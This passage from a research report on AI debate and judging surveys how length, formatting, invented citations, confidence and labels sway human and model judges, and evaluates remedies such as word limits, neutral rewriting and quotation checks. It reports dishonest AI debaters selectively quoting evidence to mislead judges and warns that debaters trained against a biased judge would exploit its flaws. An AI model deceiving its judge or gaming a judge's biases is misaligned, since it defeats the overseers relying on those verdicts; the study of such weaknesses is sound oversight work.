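An informed opponent can expose a false claim, but the judge may still favour whichever side writes more or looks better organised. Researchers have measured these preferences in detail for AI answers, because companies use side-by-side comparisons to rank and train their models.

### How much style sways a comparison

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Search Arena is a similar site for answers that draw on web searches, and SciArena is one where researchers judge answers to scientific questions. The weights below come from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues), *Search Arena* (2025) and *SciArena* (2025). The last column is the chance that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins when their lengths differ by one unit on the study's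 scale. The scales may not match exactly across studies.

| Votes | Weight on length | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | 0.238 | 56% |
| Search Arena, factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

Formatting matters much less to these voters. In the Chatbot Arena data, the weights on headings, lists and bold type were all below 0.03.

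Large differences in length strongly affect which answer wins. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Longer answers aren't necessarily better, though. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer, even where they were no safer.

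Public voters also reward citations regardless of what the sources contain. In Search Arena, citations that supported a claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.27. These voters seem to respond to the appearance of evidence, which could also explain why links are associated with deltas on the forum. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that researchers, by contrast, preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall.

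*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested whether confidence itself persuades, which the forum's matched pairs couldn't show. In the experiment, 304 people rated statements, some of them from r/changemyview, before and after reading an AI response that the researchers had rewritten to sound unsure, neutral or certain without changing its content. Ratings moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points out of 100 after unsure responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after certain ones. Sounding unsure made a response less persuasive, but sounding certain seems to have had no advantage over sounding neutral.

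Model judges respond more strongly to formatting than human readers do. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers preferred it 57% of the time.

But a judge that favors one style when two answers are equally good may not give many wrong verdicts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers and gave the wrong answer the more impressive style. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

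| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain, right one unsure | Wrong answer has professional formatting | Wrong answer has invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Formatting seems to matter mainly when two answers are otherwise close, since it seldom led the judge to pick an answer that the judge could see was wrong. Invented citations did much more harm, probably because they look like a reason to believe the claim and the judge had no way to check them. All these scores come from doctored pairs, so they don't show how many errors the judges would have made without the doctoring.

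In the toy model of a judge, the remedies below are meant to bring the style term *s* close to zero. They don't make the substance easier to follow.

### Hiding the speaker's identity and record

Removing names and past results prevents a judge from deferring to reputation, as posters apparently did when challengers had 40 or more deltas. Labels affect models too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled "expert" and its rival "unknown" than when the labels were reversed. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned such labels, so reading them would rarely reveal the problem.

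Hiding debaters' track records from the judge removes almost no information when the debaters are two copies of the same model, because they have no separate records. In other debates it can remove useful evidence, because a record of being right is a good reason to trust someone. A delta count is a much weaker reason, since it measures only how often someone has persuaded others.

Hiding a name may not be enough if other details reveal the speaker. Michael and colleagues concealed the debaters' identities until after the verdict. They also held back each speech until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write. Response time can mislead in other ways. Scale AI found that voters preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought.

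### Equal length limits

A word limit stops a debater from winning just by writing more. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge favoured debaters who aimed for 200 or 300 words over those who aimed for 100, so they capped each argument at 150 words.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured how a length limit affects judges' preference for longer summaries. They had four models summarise 200 news articles and four judges compare the summaries. When a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer summary 74% of the time. This fell to 57% when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of the article's length. The limit still allowed small differences in length, which may account for some of the remaining preference. Asking the models for a given length did not work well. Depending on the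 model, only 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, so a program had to count the words and send drafts back for revision.

The drawback of short answers is that they leave out some important points. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied models that had been told a user preferred short answers. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. The share of optional points fell further, from 45% to 23%.

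An equal word limit isn't always fair, because a false claim can take longer to refute than to make. Also limiting the number of separate claims might reduce this problem.

### Rewriting both sides in one neutral style

Another option is to have a separate model rewrite both arguments in the same plain style before the judge sees them. This could remove differences in formatting, tone, fluency and apparent confidence.

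The evidence for neutral rewriting is indirect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting answers in another style reduced models' bias towards their own answers from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Some bias remained, possibly because the models also preferred the content of their own answers. No one seems to have tested neutral rewriting in debates on questions with known answers.

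The rewriter may drop a qualification, repair a weak argument or introduce a mistake. It may also remove useful signals of doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept moves in a puzzle. When researchers who knew the solution added hedges to the messages behind wrong moves, acceptance of those moves fell from 57% to 36%, while acceptance of correct moves fell only from 79% to 74%. A neutral rewrite that deleted those hedges would have made people's decisions worse.

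But hedges are only as useful as the knowledge behind them. When the researchers added hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 50% of wrong moves and only 60% of correct ones. A sensible rewriting rule would keep any stated probability and express it in the same form for both sides. Each debater could also check the rewritten text for lost meaning before the judge sees it.

### Swapping the order

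The judge can read each pair twice, once in each order, to remove the advantage of appearing first or last. Zarei and colleagues found that order matters most when the candidates are close. When summaries were similar in length and the judges couldn't call a tie, swapping the order changed which summary they preferred in 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the original article in the prompt.

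Soumik found almost no preference for position, but the judges in that study compared identical answers and could declare a tie. The two results are compatible if judges rely on position mainly when they have to choose and can't see a difference. Consistent with this, Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by allowing ties and asking judges to assess each criterion separately.

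Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of judgments, and someone must decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict. Soumik counted conflicts as ties. On ordinary questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts from 63.5% to 68.2%. On a test where one answer was clearly better, it lowered GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%.

Part of that loss comes from the scoring. When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the pair, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so judging each pair in only one order would get about half of these cases right. Calling them ties gets them all wrong, because the test has no ties. Sending them to another judge would avoid counting them all as errors.

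When debaters take turns, reversing the order of their speeches requires running the debate again with the other side opening, because the later speech answers the earlier one. Khan and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write each round at the same time.

### Checking quotations against the source

Software can compare each quotation with the source text and mark the exact matches. This exposes invented quotations, but it helps only if the judge uses the marks. Khan and colleagues told their model judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes accepted unverified ones. Deleting unverified quotations before judging would be safer.

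An accurate quotation can still mislead. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, where the expert had no opponent, dishonest experts quoted genuine passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that contradicted it. When human judges reached the wrong verdict, their inability to get the missing evidence from the expert contributed in 74% of cases. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. But some true answers are hard to prove with a short quotation, and this contributed to 26% of the wrong verdicts in the debates.

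The check also needs a source that everyone accepts. For a claim about the effects of a tax, a program would have to confirm that the cited report exists and supports the claim. *Search Arena* used a language model to label each cited web page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Such labels could be wrong, but they give a judge more information than a link alone. Where no check is possible, a warning helps. Yin and colleagues told judges in advance that appeals to authority might mislead them, which produced the gains in the last column of their results above.

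### Adjusting scores for length and formatting

The remedies so far change what the judge sees. A statistical adjustment instead leaves the votes alone and estimates what they would have been without differences in style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method behind the site's adjusted rankings. In its simplest form, the model is

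log-odds that A beats B = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + *w* × (*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>).

Here *q* is the quality of each model's answers, *x* is a feature of style such as length, and *w* is the weight that voters give to that feature. Each additional feature, such as the number of headings, adds its own term. The regression can separate *q* from *w* because the difference in length between the same two models' answers varies from question to question. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, *w* will be positive.

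Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes and A's answers are one unit longer. The log-odds of A winning are log(0.64/0.36), or 0.58. If *w* is 0.33, about the figure for Search Arena, length accounts for 0.33 and quality for the remaining 0.25. Log-odds of 0.25 correspond to a 56% chance of winning, so A's lead over B shrinks from 28 points to 12. If A's answers were two units longer, A's adjusted chance of winning would be 48%, slightly lower than B's.

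Such adjustments have changed real rankings. When Scale AI controlled for length in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to a model judge's verdicts.

The method takes little computation, but it needs many votes and corrects averages, so it can't reliably correct the verdict in a single debate. It also adjusts only for the features included in its formula. A system trained to maximise an adjusted score would not be rewarded for padding its answers, but it could still exploit a feature missing from the formula.

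### When length and links carry information

All of these remedies can remove evidence along with style, most clearly in the regression. An answer may be unusually long because it contains more useful information. Then *w* partly measures quality, and subtracting the whole length term penalises the better model. In the example, if half of *w* reflected useful content, the fair figure for A would be about 60%, not 56%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may be correlated with quality in ways their analysis can't detect.

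SciArena's own analysis found that the researchers who vote on the site favoured longer answers, but this may largely have been a preference for more information. Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for length in votes from the same site once they controlled for several features of citations and for how much content each answer contained that the other lacked.

To tell style from substance, researchers have to vary one without the other, which Tan and colleagues' truncation test could not do.

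### A test that holds content fixed

Such a test could use questions with known answers, each with one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Researchers would write a padded version of each argument, with more words but no new claims, and show each judge one of the four possible pairings. Each judge should see a question only once, so that nobody recognises the arguments. The accuracies below are invented.

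| Which argument is padded | Accuracy if the judge ignores padding | Accuracy if padding sways the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 75% |
| Only the right one | 75% | 84% |
| Only the wrong one | 75% | 65% |
| Both | 75% | 75% |

The gap between the two middle rows measures the influence of padding. To test whether length can also be useful, the researchers would add a condition in which both sides lengthen their arguments with further reasons. If accuracy then rises above 75%, the extra words contain information that the judge can use. If a judge shows both effects, the best rule would be to give both sides the same generous word limit.

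Soumik ran a partial version of this test. In one set of pairs, the longer answer expanded on the shorter one without adding facts. In the other, the shorter answer was a complete answer with parts removed. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the padded answer far more often than the concise one, and chose the complete answer over the cut one 88% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer answer would choose the complete answer every time, so the 88% alone isn't evidence of good judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the concise answer to the padded one but chose the complete answer in 96% of cases, so it was clearly responding to more than length.

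The same design works for formatting and confidence. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote each answer to add a style feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two rewritten versions with each other.

Citations need a different design because a real source is part of an argument's content. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) introduces a benchmark that combines true and false claims with real and invented citations. Testing judges with and without access to the sources would show whether they can use a citation as evidence or only respond to its presence.

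### What the forum's records can contribute

The forum's records are a good source of cues to test, such as length, links, definitive wording, personal stories, concessions and visible status, all of which appear in arguments people wrote to change a real person's mind. The records also show which cues tend to occur together, so researchers can test combinations, such as a long reply with a personal story and a link.

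The online records also supply realistic arguments, including the digressions and uneven reasoning that invented examples often lack. Posts that make factual claims would be the most useful, provided that researchers can establish whether the claims are true. Every top-level reply is supposed to challenge the original post, so two such replies from the same thread usually don't form a debate. A researcher could pair a reply with the original post, or commission a defence of the poster's view.

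Going further and training a judge to predict deltas would be a mistake, because the judge would be rewarded for agreeing with the posters, whatever had persuaded them. If long replies, high status or invented experiences win deltas, the judge would learn to favour them. Deltas don't show whether an argument is correct, so the training might teach the judge nothing about which side is right. Telling the trained model to act as an impartial observer probably wouldn't fix this, since in the test by Chen, Chen and Li that instruction mainly made models accept fewer replies.

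Style already influences models trained on human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined data in which people had chosen between two answers. When only one answer contained jargon, people slightly preferred it, choosing it 54.4% of the time. Yet reward models trained on this kind of data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed in jargon. The researchers then added training examples that marked the artificially styled answer as worse, which reduced disagreement with people across five style features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

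The damage would grow if developers then used the judge to train debaters, because the debaters would search for arguments that exploit the posters' mistakes.

A judge should instead learn from questions with known answers, including many where the wrong side has the better style. A model that predicts deltas might still be useful for flagging arguments. If it predicts that an argument will persuade people but the judge finds little support for the conclusion, a person could examine the argument more closely.
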